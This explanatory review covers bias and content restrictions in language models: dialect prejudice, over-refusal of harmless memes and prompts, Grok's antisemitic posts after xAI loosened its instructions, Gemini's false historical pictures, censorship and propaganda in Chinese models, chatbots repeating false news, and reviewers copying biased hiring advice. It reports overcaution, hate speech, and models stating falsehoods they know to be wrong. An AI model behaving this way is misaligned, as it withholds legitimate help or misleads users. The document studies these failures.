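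Dialect prejudice persists in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, they rated the standard English versions as more articulate, by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations. When the models rated both versions together, as a system ranking job applicants might, most gaps between the ratings widened, and DeepSeek-V3's grew by 52% on average.

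Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in widened the side-by-side gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, who found less bias when they explicitly named a racial group. Both findings may hold, because Kondapally's team named a dialect instead. Developers may have trained their models to speak well of Black people without teaching them anything about African American English.

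In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two openly available models to complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, but hardly ever when the instruction was in African American English or Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English. This suggests that refusals depend heavily on explicit mentions of identity. The answers to the dialect prompts were also less sanitised, particularly on politics and religion, though a more negative answer isn't necessarily hateful. The researchers wrote the dialect instructions with help from a language model, so real speakers might get different answers.

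These experiments strongly support the claim that training against open racism leaves dialect prejudice in place. They don't show that this training leads to more slurs or abuse. The remaining prejudice appears in ratings and decisions, so a test for hate speech alone would miss it.

### Does a model need to see hate to recognise it?

Filtering hateful text out of the training data could backfire if the model then never learns what hate speech is. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained copies of OLMo 1B on a constant amount of C4 and added text from 4chan, a forum known for extreme content, raising its share from 0% to 25% across the copies.

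As the forum's share rose, the models got better at recognising toxic text but also wrote more of it. This pattern changed when the researchers applied methods for reducing toxicity. The table shows average toxicity, from 0 to 100, for continuations of ToxiGen prompts.

| Method | C4 only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
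| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts the model's internal values away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it writes. This can reduce toxicity without damaging much else if the model represents toxicity separately from other things, but it disturbs those other things if the representations overlap. The researchers found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the model's internal values more accurately when its training data included the forum.

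Strong steering made the model trained with 4chan text worse at predicting ordinary text than the C4 model (a loss of 3.23 compared with 2.88). It is fairer to compare the two with weaker steering on the model trained with 4chan text. That model then had a toxicity of 16.3 and a loss of 2.65, both lower than the C4 model's under strong steering. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again.

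These results make the risk of filtering plausible, but they come from small models trained on at most 26 billion tokens. The models trained with 4chan text were also trained on more text in total. Toxicity was scored with Perspective API, whose early versions scored harmless mentions of some groups too high, and Li and colleagues did not report results by group. The benefit also depends on detoxifying the model afterwards, because without that step the model trained on 4chan produces more toxic text.

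A safety filter may also stop a model from flagging hate that it can recognise, by blocking the request. This matters for memes, where the hate often lies in the combination of words and picture. For example, a compliment on how someone smells becomes an insult next to a picture of a skunk. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (Selvanayagam and Kurti, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 500 memes from the training set of the Hateful Memes Challenge, a public dataset. The model processed 487 successfully but refused to judge 144 of them (30%). Some of the refused memes were harmless, including a popular picture of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing.

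The researchers then sent the 144 pictures without their text. The model refused 72 of them again and described the other 72. Selvanayagam and Kurti conclude that two separate filters, one for pictures and one for text, block memes before the model can process the two together. The test doesn't establish this, because they never sent the text alone. The text, its combination with the picture, or the instruction to look for hate might have triggered the refusals of the 72 memes whose pictures passed. The study's accuracy figures are also unclear, because the table of correct and incorrect verdicts supposedly leaves out refusals, but its entries add up to all 487 memes.

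These refusals are a problem for anyone who uses such a model as a moderator. A website that treats a refusal as a sign that nothing is wrong will leave hateful memes up, while one that treats every refusal as a sign of hate will remove harmless ones. The study shows that refusals can block detection, but it did not test a real website, so it does not show that they increase hate speech.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

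On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot that replies to users on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Elon Musk's company xAI, which ran Grok at the time, paused the chatbot's replies that evening.

Over the previous weekend, xAI had changed its published instructions for Grok. PolitiFact quotes the new instructions, which told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Fortune (2025) adds that such claims were supposed to be substantiated. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI removed the directive on the day of the posts.

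The company's own explanation focused on other instructions. In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), it blamed an update to the software around the language model, not the model itself. It said that obsolete code had made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July.

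xAI said that it had run experiments to find the lines responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces the three it identified. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

None of these lines is an instruction to produce hate speech, but together they can lead to it. If a user posts something antisemitic, a reply that matches its tone is likely to be antisemitic too, and the line about causing offence removes one restraint. Someone who tested the instructions only on friendly posts might not notice the problem.

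Mirroring may not explain everything, since Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references that users hadn't prompted. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content, and noted that such models first learn from unfiltered online text. Instructions can only bring out what a model is able to write, so xAI's claim that the fault was independent of the model is at best partly right.

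There is other evidence that the wording of Grok's instructions matters. NPR recalls that in May 2025 Grok denied the Holocaust and repeated false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. According to The Decoder, The New York Times later asked Grok 41 political questions under several past versions of its instructions, and the answers changed with the version. That comparison isolates the effect of instructions better than xAI's account does, though it concerned politics and not hate speech.

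The case is the clearest example of a design fault, here faulty instructions, leading directly to hate speech in public. But because xAI had loosened Grok's limits, the posts are not evidence that excess caution produces hate. Google's Gemini showed the opposite fault, overcorrection, when it generated historically inaccurate pictures in 2024.

The posts also affected the newer Grok 4. According to an xAI statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI changed the instructions again.

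### How much hate speech do restrictions prevent?

Khorramrouz and Levy had people check a sample of 500 responses. In that sample, the models refused 86% of the hateful requests, complied with a disclaimer in 9.6% and complied without one in 3.8%. Base models don't usually decline requests, so restrictions probably caused most of these refusals, though some might have occurred without safety training. Llama fulfilled requests about twice as often as the other models, so the benefit of restrictions depends on the developer.

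The benefit is also smaller for some methods. In Li and colleagues' experiment, preference tuning lowered the toxicity of the model trained only on C4 by 2.5 points out of 100. By contrast, post-training reduced agreement with openly prejudiced associations by 41 points in the Llama 3 model that Sun and colleagues tested.

These gains are a strong reason to repair uneven restrictions instead of removing them. In the invented example of groups A and B, the restricted model still wrote 25 hateful texts. Lowering the refusal rate for group A to 80% would protect both groups equally but raise the total to 40. Raising the rate for group B to 95% would also protect them equally and cut the total to 10, provided that the model learns to recognise hateful requests instead of refusing everything that mentions group B.

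## Can badly designed restrictions lead to false news and false history?

A restriction causes a falsehood if the model would have been accurate without it. This excludes fake news that people use a model to write and mistakes about facts the model never learned, such as dates. The best test would compare one model with and without the restriction, but outsiders can rarely do that. Instead, they can repeat a request and change only the detail that should trigger the restriction, such as the country. They can also compare models from different developers, but this is less reliable because the models differ in many other ways.

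In one clear case, Google has admitted that an adjustment for diversity produced false pictures of the past. Restrictions on political topics in Chinese models mostly lead to refusals and one-sided answers, and sometimes to plain falsehoods. But a chatbot can also spread falsehoods if it starts answering news questions it used to decline.

### Gemini's pictures of the past

In February 2024, Google let users of its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people. Gemini soon produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings (Gizmodo, 2024), and appeared to refuse requests for pictures of White people. Google switched the feature off about three weeks after launching it. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at the company, explained why in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

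Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. According to Raghavan, the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts that it classified as sensitive.

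The prompts "a football player" and "a German soldier in 1943" both leave out ethnicity, but in the second, the date and the army largely determine it. A rule that checks only whether the user named an ethnicity would treat the two prompts alike. As a hypothetical example, suppose it then picks one of five ethnic groups at random. Four out of five pictures would show someone who isn't White. That is harmless for football players but badly wrong for the German army of 1943, because pictures of it should follow the historical record instead of giving each group an equal share.

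Raghavan didn't say how the tuning worked. Google may have added words to users' prompts, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2, or changed the model itself. But Google could inspect its own system and had little reason to blame the tuning if something else was at fault, so its account is good evidence that the tuning caused the false pictures.

Google promised to test the feature extensively before turning it back on. Its newer image models draw people, but almost all the people generated in Balestri's 2026 test looked White, so any remaining adjustment for ethnic diversity had little visible effect there. But the model had also changed in other ways since 2024, and Balestri didn't ask for historical scenes.

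### Restrictions that a state requires

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to avoid content that undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) compared four Chinese models with five from the United States. They asked 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times per model. Many questions were about dissidents, protests and other subjects that the Chinese government has censored online.

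The table shows results for questions in Chinese. A "wholly wrong" answer lacks the key facts. For example, the key facts about Gao Yu are that she is a journalist and was arrested. The last column is calculated on the assumption that the wholly wrong answers are a share of all responses, including refusals.

| Model | Refused | Wholly wrong | Wholly wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
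| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | 8% | 21% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% | 22% | 34% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| OpenAI's GPT models | under 3% | 6–10% | 6–10% |

BaiChuan was wholly wrong on about a fifth of the questions it answered. Its accuracy in the third column is close to that of the GPT models only because it answered so few questions. ChatGLM was no worse than the GPT models. The program's accuracy ratings matched those of human judges 83% of the time, so small differences in the table mean little.

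Pan and Xu found three kinds of wholly wrong answer. Some disputed the question, as when a model replied that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main point, as when an answer about internet censorship never mentioned the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. The rest were made up, including one model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's 22% counts all three kinds, so the share of its answers that stated something false is lower.

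Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, separated these categories for four small, openly available models. The models answered 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. Each model answered every question twice, once while Frank altered its internal values, which turned out not to matter. People then sorted the answers, some of which could fit more than one category.

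| Model (developer) | Accurate | Wrong facts | Party propaganda | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 88% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 34% | 19% | 9% | 59% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 3% | 22% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (DeepSeek) | 0% | 34% | 78% | 41% | 0% |

Ranking the models by how often they refused would be misleading, because GLM-4 refused most often and was by far the most accurate, while Qwen2.5 never refused and nearly always repeated the Communist Party's line. The factual errors are harder to attribute to censorship than the propaganda is. Microsoft's model, which isn't Chinese, got facts wrong in 6 of its 32 answers (19%), compared with 7 for Qwen2.5, and small models make many mistakes about history anyway. The raters also agreed much more on what was propaganda (kappa 0.79) than on what was factually wrong (0.54).

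Frank argues that Alibaba's models have moved from refusing to answering in an approved way. On the same 16 questions, Qwen2.5-7B refused one in an automated count, Qwen3-8B refused four, and two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none. Another AI model, Gemini, rated how closely the remaining answers followed the party's line, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda). The average rose from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to 5.00.

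Refusals therefore rose before they fell, and the rise in propaganda is small. Two answers from the larger Qwen3.5 model were also short stock replies that Gemini rated as close to refusals. Gemini tends to label answers politically evasive when people don't. In a related test, it labelled 43 answers evasive, and a human rater agreed on only 14. But the newest models' lack of refusals clearly doesn't mean they answer freely.

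*Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a similar split among three Chinese chatbots given more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. DeepSeek refused most often but did so openly, so users could at least tell that something was missing. Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen gave longer answers that were sometimes completely misleading.

Russian models, like Chinese ones, avoid domestic politics. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found very high refusal rates when researchers asked GigaChat and YandexGPT in Russian about political figures. Some of the refusals in that study were replies that the model didn't know the person. Pan and Xu's count has the same weakness, because it includes short replies with phrases such as "I do not know".

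### Changing only the country

Comparisons between Chinese and American models depend heavily on which models are tested. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested four of each on political requests and equally harmful requests on other subjects. The Chinese models' refusal rate, relative to the American models', was 18.4 percentage points higher for political requests than for the others. A difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.243), and it disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were excluded.

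They got a much clearer result by asking each model for help with the same lawful, peaceful political activities, such as organising a petition, and changing only the cities and the name of the government. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

| Developers | China | A foreign democracy | A fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
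| American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, wrote a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but wouldn't do so for Chinese cities. The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the campaign supported the government. They still refused 42% of the requests that criticised a government but didn't involve organising anyone.

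In Chinese, the models refused less often but deflected more. They redirected users to official channels or gave heavily qualified answers in 23% of cases, compared with 2% in English. The difference in refusal rates between China and the foreign country was 42 percentage points smaller in Chinese than in English. Counting deflections as failures to help restored only part of that difference.

These were requests for help, not questions of fact, so a refusal didn't give anyone a false account of events. But the experiment shows that the models react to China itself, not just to politics or protest.

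### Could the training data explain the gap?

A Chinese model might give a false or one-sided answer without any deliberate restriction. Decades of censorship have removed many events from the Chinese-language web, and state media fill some of the space. In a *Nature* study described by Fortune (2026), Waight and colleagues examined Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of training text. Liu and colleagues, citing this study, say that training on state-controlled media can make a model portray a country's leaders and institutions more favourably. This affects Western models too, because they also learn from the web.

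Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English to test whether censored Chinese text was the whole cause. If it were, the difference between languages should be large. Every model refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions, so they weren't just worse or more cautious in general.

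The second comparison is weaker evidence against the training-data explanation than it looks. Censors target sensitive material, so a model trained on what remains would also do worst on sensitive questions. Pan and Xu also point out that ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in their study released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least. This is consistent with the rules having an effect, but ChatGLM is a single model with academic roots, and they don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the gap.

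The results of the petition experiment are harder to explain by missing data. A model that can plan a petition for Toronto has most of the information it needs to plan one for Beijing. It might still have learned from ordinary text that petitions are riskier in China. The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, by 23 points, which gives a rough idea of how much such associations could matter. The difference for the Chinese models was 62 points. If the same influences affected both groups equally, they would account for little more than a third of the Chinese models' extra refusals.

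Some models refuse questions or give false answers on subjects they can describe accurately. GLM-Z1, another model that Frank tested, answered all 32 English questions accurately, including those about Tiananmen, but refused to discuss some of the same subjects in Chinese. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about Tiananmen or the Falun Gong religious movement but occasionally answer the same kinds of question correctly.

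The cause of a difference in slant between languages is less clear than the cause of a difference in refusals. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025), from the US government institute NIST, found that this Chinese model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Post-training could cause that, but so could state media in the Chinese training text. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports almost identical answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese, but that test used public chatbots, whose operators can add filters that a downloaded model doesn't have.

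Training data can explain some of the slant, particularly in Chinese, but it doesn't explain well why refusals depend on the country or the language when the model has the relevant knowledge. Most of those refusals probably come from post-training or filters. It is less certain how many of the false statements come from the same sources.

Pan and Xu warn that companies outside China may spread the censorship by building on Chinese models. One early test suggests this doesn't always happen. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the company CTGT trained a new model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model's answer was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model's answer was that evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models,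 and it sells customised models, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

### Fewer refusals and more false news

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims. In August 2024, the leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of their responses and gave no real answer in 31%. A year later, they repeated false claims in 35% of their responses and always answered, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025).

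The title is accurate, but the share of responses that debunked the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard acknowledges in its press release that its broader failure rate, which counts non-answers as failures, fell from 49% to 35%. Of the answers the chatbots gave, 26% were false in 2024 (18 out of 69) and 35% in 2025. The chatbots may have become less accurate, or they may have started answering harder questions that they used to decline.

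Each audit uses ten false claims, and NewsGuard writes three kinds of prompt for each one (Euronews, 2025). A neutral prompt asks about the claim, a leading prompt assumes it is true, and a malicious prompt tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The malicious prompts imitate someone who wants to deceive others, so part of the 35% does not concern restrictions that mislead honest users.

The bigger weakness is that there are only ten claims. They change with the news, and some are much harder to check than others. The table's debunking rates for both Augusts were calculated by subtracting the other two figures from 100%.

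| Audit | Repeated the false claim | No answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The fall in non-answers is large and steady across these audits, but the near doubling of false claims depends heavily on the month. In NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the chatbots repeated only slightly more falsehoods than in August 2024 and debunked far more. The rate of false claims in the first audit of 2026 was somewhat above 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026).

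The audits also can't isolate the effect of looser restrictions. Developers made chatbots more willing to answer and gave them access to the web in the same period, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out. A chatbot that once said its information ended in 2023 did so because it didn't have the news, not because of a restriction on content. Once it could search, it could find both the truth and the propaganda planted for it.

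A newer test better reflects ordinary use. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. Researchers asked six popular chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each story, with no malicious prompts. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. For example, Russia had shelled a historic monastery, and when asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

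NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the false story, and a search failed if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. Including the Russian search engine Yandex may have made search look worse on Russian stories. Google objected that the questions were rare and that some answers counted as failures contained useful context.

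The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots. Microsoft's Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, but this didn't make the summaries accurate, since most of them failed to debunk the story. After NPR told Microsoft which questions had produced faulty summaries, Bing stopped showing summaries for them.

### What voters lack when a chatbot declines

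Questions about elections carry all of these risks, because they concern politics, current events and sometimes rumours. Developers can reduce the risk of false answers by having the chatbot decline such questions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* found that the public version of Gemini refused questions about political figures more often overall than most other models, because of its safety filters. The study didn't test questions about voting, but a filter that reacts to politicians' names would also block many harmless questions from voters.

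How much a refusal harms a voter depends on the question. Someone who asks for the registration deadline needs one fact, which an election authority publishes, so a refusal that links to the authority delays them by only a minute. If there is no link and the deadline is that day, they could lose their chance to vote. Someone who asks how two candidates differ on housing loses a summary that may be hard to find elsewhere. Someone who has read that a candidate has withdrawn, and asks why, may take a refusal as a sign that the story is true but sensitive.

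In his explanation of the Gemini pictures, Raghavan recommended Google Search for current events and other contested topics. That was reasonable advice in early 2024. But in NPR's 2026 test, search results left false stories unchallenged more often than chatbots did, so sending voters from a chatbot to a page of links no longer seems safer by default.

### When is a refusal better than an answer?

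One can estimate whether the chatbots of August 2025 informed people better than those of a year earlier. Count each correct answer as one unit of good, each false answer as h units of harm, and each refusal as zero. Per response, the totals are

2024: 0.51 − 0.18h

2025: 0.65 − 0.35h

The older and newer chatbots score equally when a false answer does about 0.8 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Below that ratio, the newer chatbots are better because their additional correct answers outweigh their additional false ones. If a false answer does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the older chatbots score about zero (−0.03) and the newer ones −0.40. In that case, a chatbot should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

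By this reasoning, refusing to answer makes the most sense during breaking news, before reliable reports exist. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Waiting for a fact check helps but isn't always enough. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got false answers from several chatbots both before and after it published articles on the claims.

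The case for answering is much stronger when the history is well documented. Many reliable accounts of the Tiananmen killings exist, and at least some of the models that refuse to discuss them have learned the facts. Such refusals can also mislead. If a chatbot declines questions about one government's abuses but answers questions about another's, its users get a distorted picture even if every answer is true.

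A chatbot can also answer and make clear how good the evidence is. When NewsGuard's researchers asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. Meta AI handled a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France less well. It attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it. It mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, so a refusal would have been better for readers who stopped after the first few lines.

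## How do reviewers' own biases shape what is done with AI output?

Reviewers of a model's output may correct its bias, copy it, or follow the model only where its advice suits their own views. Copying can come from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Selective adherence means following a machine's advice mainly when it agrees with one's own stereotypes.

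Suppose a hiring model has to choose between a White candidate and an equally qualified Black candidate 100 times. A biased model recommends the White candidate 70 times, and a fair one 50 times. A selective reviewer who prefers White candidates accepts every recommendation of a White candidate but overrules half of the recommendations of a Black candidate.

| Reviewer | White candidates chosen, biased model | White candidates chosen, fair model |
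|---|---|---|
| Corrects the model | 50 | 50 |
| Copies the model | 70 | 50 |
| Follows it selectively | 85 | 75 |

The selective reviewer makes the outcome more skewed than the biased model's advice, and switching to a fair model only partly helps.

### Copying a biased hiring assistant

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations, half of them well-paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-paid, such as usher. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the five candidates were qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. All the names were men's, and most CVs also signalled race through student and heritage organisations.

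The researchers had other people rate the work histories beforehand and used the four most similar ones for each job. Anyone who chose three qualified candidates had to pick two from one racial group and one from the other, and the groups differed in little except race. The study measured how often White candidates were in the majority.

Each participant worked through one scenario without AI and then three with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had written themselves. One set of recommendations was neutral, one moderately biased and one extremely biased. For the moderate bias, the researchers copied the rates at which three real language models had favoured White candidates in a similar task, or reversed those rates. The results cover 1,526 scenarios.

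| How often the AI favoured White candidates | White majority chosen, well-paid jobs | White majority chosen, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 85% |
| About 75% | 75% | 70% |
| 50% | 49% | 54% |
| About 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 0% | 9% | 14% |
| No AI | 49% | 41% |

Participants had no significant racial preference when they worked alone or with neutral AI advice. When the AI's advice was biased, they nearly matched its skew, whichever group it favoured.

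The 90% figure somewhat overstates how closely people followed the AI, because someone who ignored it would still match it about half the time. If a share f of decisions followed the AI and the rest were coin tosses, then

f + (1 − f) × 0.5 = 0.90

which gives f = 0.8. The figure also doesn't mean that 90% of the people chosen were White, since White candidates could fill at most two of the three places.

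*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) says that participants pushed back only when the AI's bias was extreme. The figures are weak evidence of that, because the gap between the AI's advice and people's choices would grow with the AI's bias even if nobody noticed the bias. If people followed the AI in 80% of decisions and tossed a coin in the rest, they would favour White candidates 90% of the time when the AI always did, a gap of 10 points, and 70% of the time when the AI did so 75% of the time, a gap of 5 points.

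The design also made it easy to follow the AI. Participants had to choose among candidates, four of whom were equally good, so they could use the recommendation as a tie-breaker without giving up a better candidate. The experiment shows that people copy a bias when little else separates the candidates, but not that they would pass over a clearly better one. Some participants may also have paid little attention. In 15% of the original scenarios, participants chose the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended, and the researchers excluded those scenarios.

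People with a low opinion of the AI's recommendations could still be swayed by them. Among those who called the recommendations poor, extreme advice against White candidates lowered the chance that they chose a White majority for well-paid jobs by 45 percentage points. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when extreme advice matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that a bias is easier to notice when it matches a familiar stereotype. This analysis was exploratory, and participants gave their opinions only after making their choices.

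### Did the participants' own attitudes matter?

Participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how fast people sort words or pictures when two categories share a key. Someone who sorts faster when "White" and "high status" share a key probably associates the two. On average, participants sorted faster with this pairing, though the associations were small (0.26 to 0.47, on a scale where 0.8 counts as large).

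These scores didn't help predict whom participants chose. Neither did their stated beliefs about each group's competence, their hiring experience or their familiarity with AI in hiring. So the skew in their choices came mainly from the recommendations, and an employer couldn't have avoided it by selecting reviewers who scored well on the test.

Some participants took the association test before screening CVs and others took it afterwards. Wilson and colleagues report that taking it first can raise the selection of candidates who don't fit the stereotype by 13%. For well-paid jobs, the preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0% and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7%. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the change came from participants choosing fewer Asian candidates for low-paid jobs.

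This finding is tentative. The order of the tasks interacted significantly with the type of job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, and the effect didn't depend significantly on what the AI recommended. The test may have made people think more about stereotypes in general, but the results don't show that it helped them resist a biased AI.

### Recruiters at a Danish job site

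In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. They analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI system suggested 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look at the suggestions before running their own searches, or skip them. They contacted an average of 23 people per vacancy.

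The study measures gender balance with the ratio

P(contacted | woman) / P(contacted | man)

If recruiters contact 10% of the men in the database and 8% of the women, the ratio is 0.8. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. To calculate the ratio for the AI alone, Kaya and Bogers used its top suggestions for each vacancy, matching the number of candidates the recruiter had contacted.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio |
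|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's suggestions | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the suggestions first | 0.85 |
| – people they contacted from the suggestions | 0.79 |
| – people they found in later searches | 0.88 |

For the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters looked at the AI's suggestions, the ratio was 0.71 among its top suggestions and 0.85 among the people the recruiters contacted, so the recruiters brought the result closer to equal rates. Because both figures cover the same vacancies, a difference in the type of job can't explain the gap.

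It is less certain that looking at the AI's suggestions made recruiters fairer than they would have been alone. Recruiters decided when to look, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. If they skipped the suggestions more often for construction jobs, for instance, their unaided searches would turn up fewer women even if the AI had no influence. The gap is also small. The paper's text gives it as 0.063, but the figures in its table give 0.854 − 0.813 = 0.041.

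The main ratio compares the people recruiters contacted with everyone whose CV was online, qualified or not, so the mix of vacancies may explain some of the shortage of women among those contacted. It can't explain all of it, because when Kaya and Bogers compared candidates within 87 job categories, they found that recruiters contacted women at a lower rate than men in about 85% of them. In childcare, where women had 64% of the CVs, the ratio was 0.73.

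Personal prejudice against women is hard to identify as the cause because Jobindex hid names, photos, birth dates and gender. Differences between individual recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance, which is evidence against a few prejudiced recruiters causing the result. A bias shared by all recruiters wouldn't show up in this figure, however.

### Why the two studies disagree

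Wilson's participants copied the AI's bias, while the Danish recruiters reduced it. One reason may be that the recruiters had more candidates to choose from. They viewed an average of 106 CVs per vacancy and could search for anyone the AI had missed. Wilson's participants had to choose from five people, two of whom the AI might have endorsed.

The recruiters may also have looked more closely. When they worked without the AI's suggestions, the ratio was 0.69 both among candidates whose summaries they saw and among those whose CVs they opened, but 0.81 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers attribute the rise to closer scrutiny. They also suggest that recruiters may try to assemble a diverse list, though with gender hidden, they would have to guess it from the rest of the CV.

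Wilson's participants could see each candidate's race and could have noticed that the AI always favoured one group. Because gender was hidden, the recruiters couldn't easily spot the gender skew in the AI's suggestions, so they probably reduced it unintentionally, by judging candidates on other grounds.

The results are also more similar than they seem, because both groups ended up between the AI's bias and equal treatment, though Wilson's participants were much closer to the AI. The Danish recruiters contacted relatively fewer women from the AI's suggestions than from their later searches, so the suggestions still pulled the final list toward men. Wilson's participants made less skewed choices than the AI recommended when its advice was most extreme.

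### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with people who make such decisions for a living. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for a job. They also received some money and chose how much to pay back, as a stand-in for a loan.

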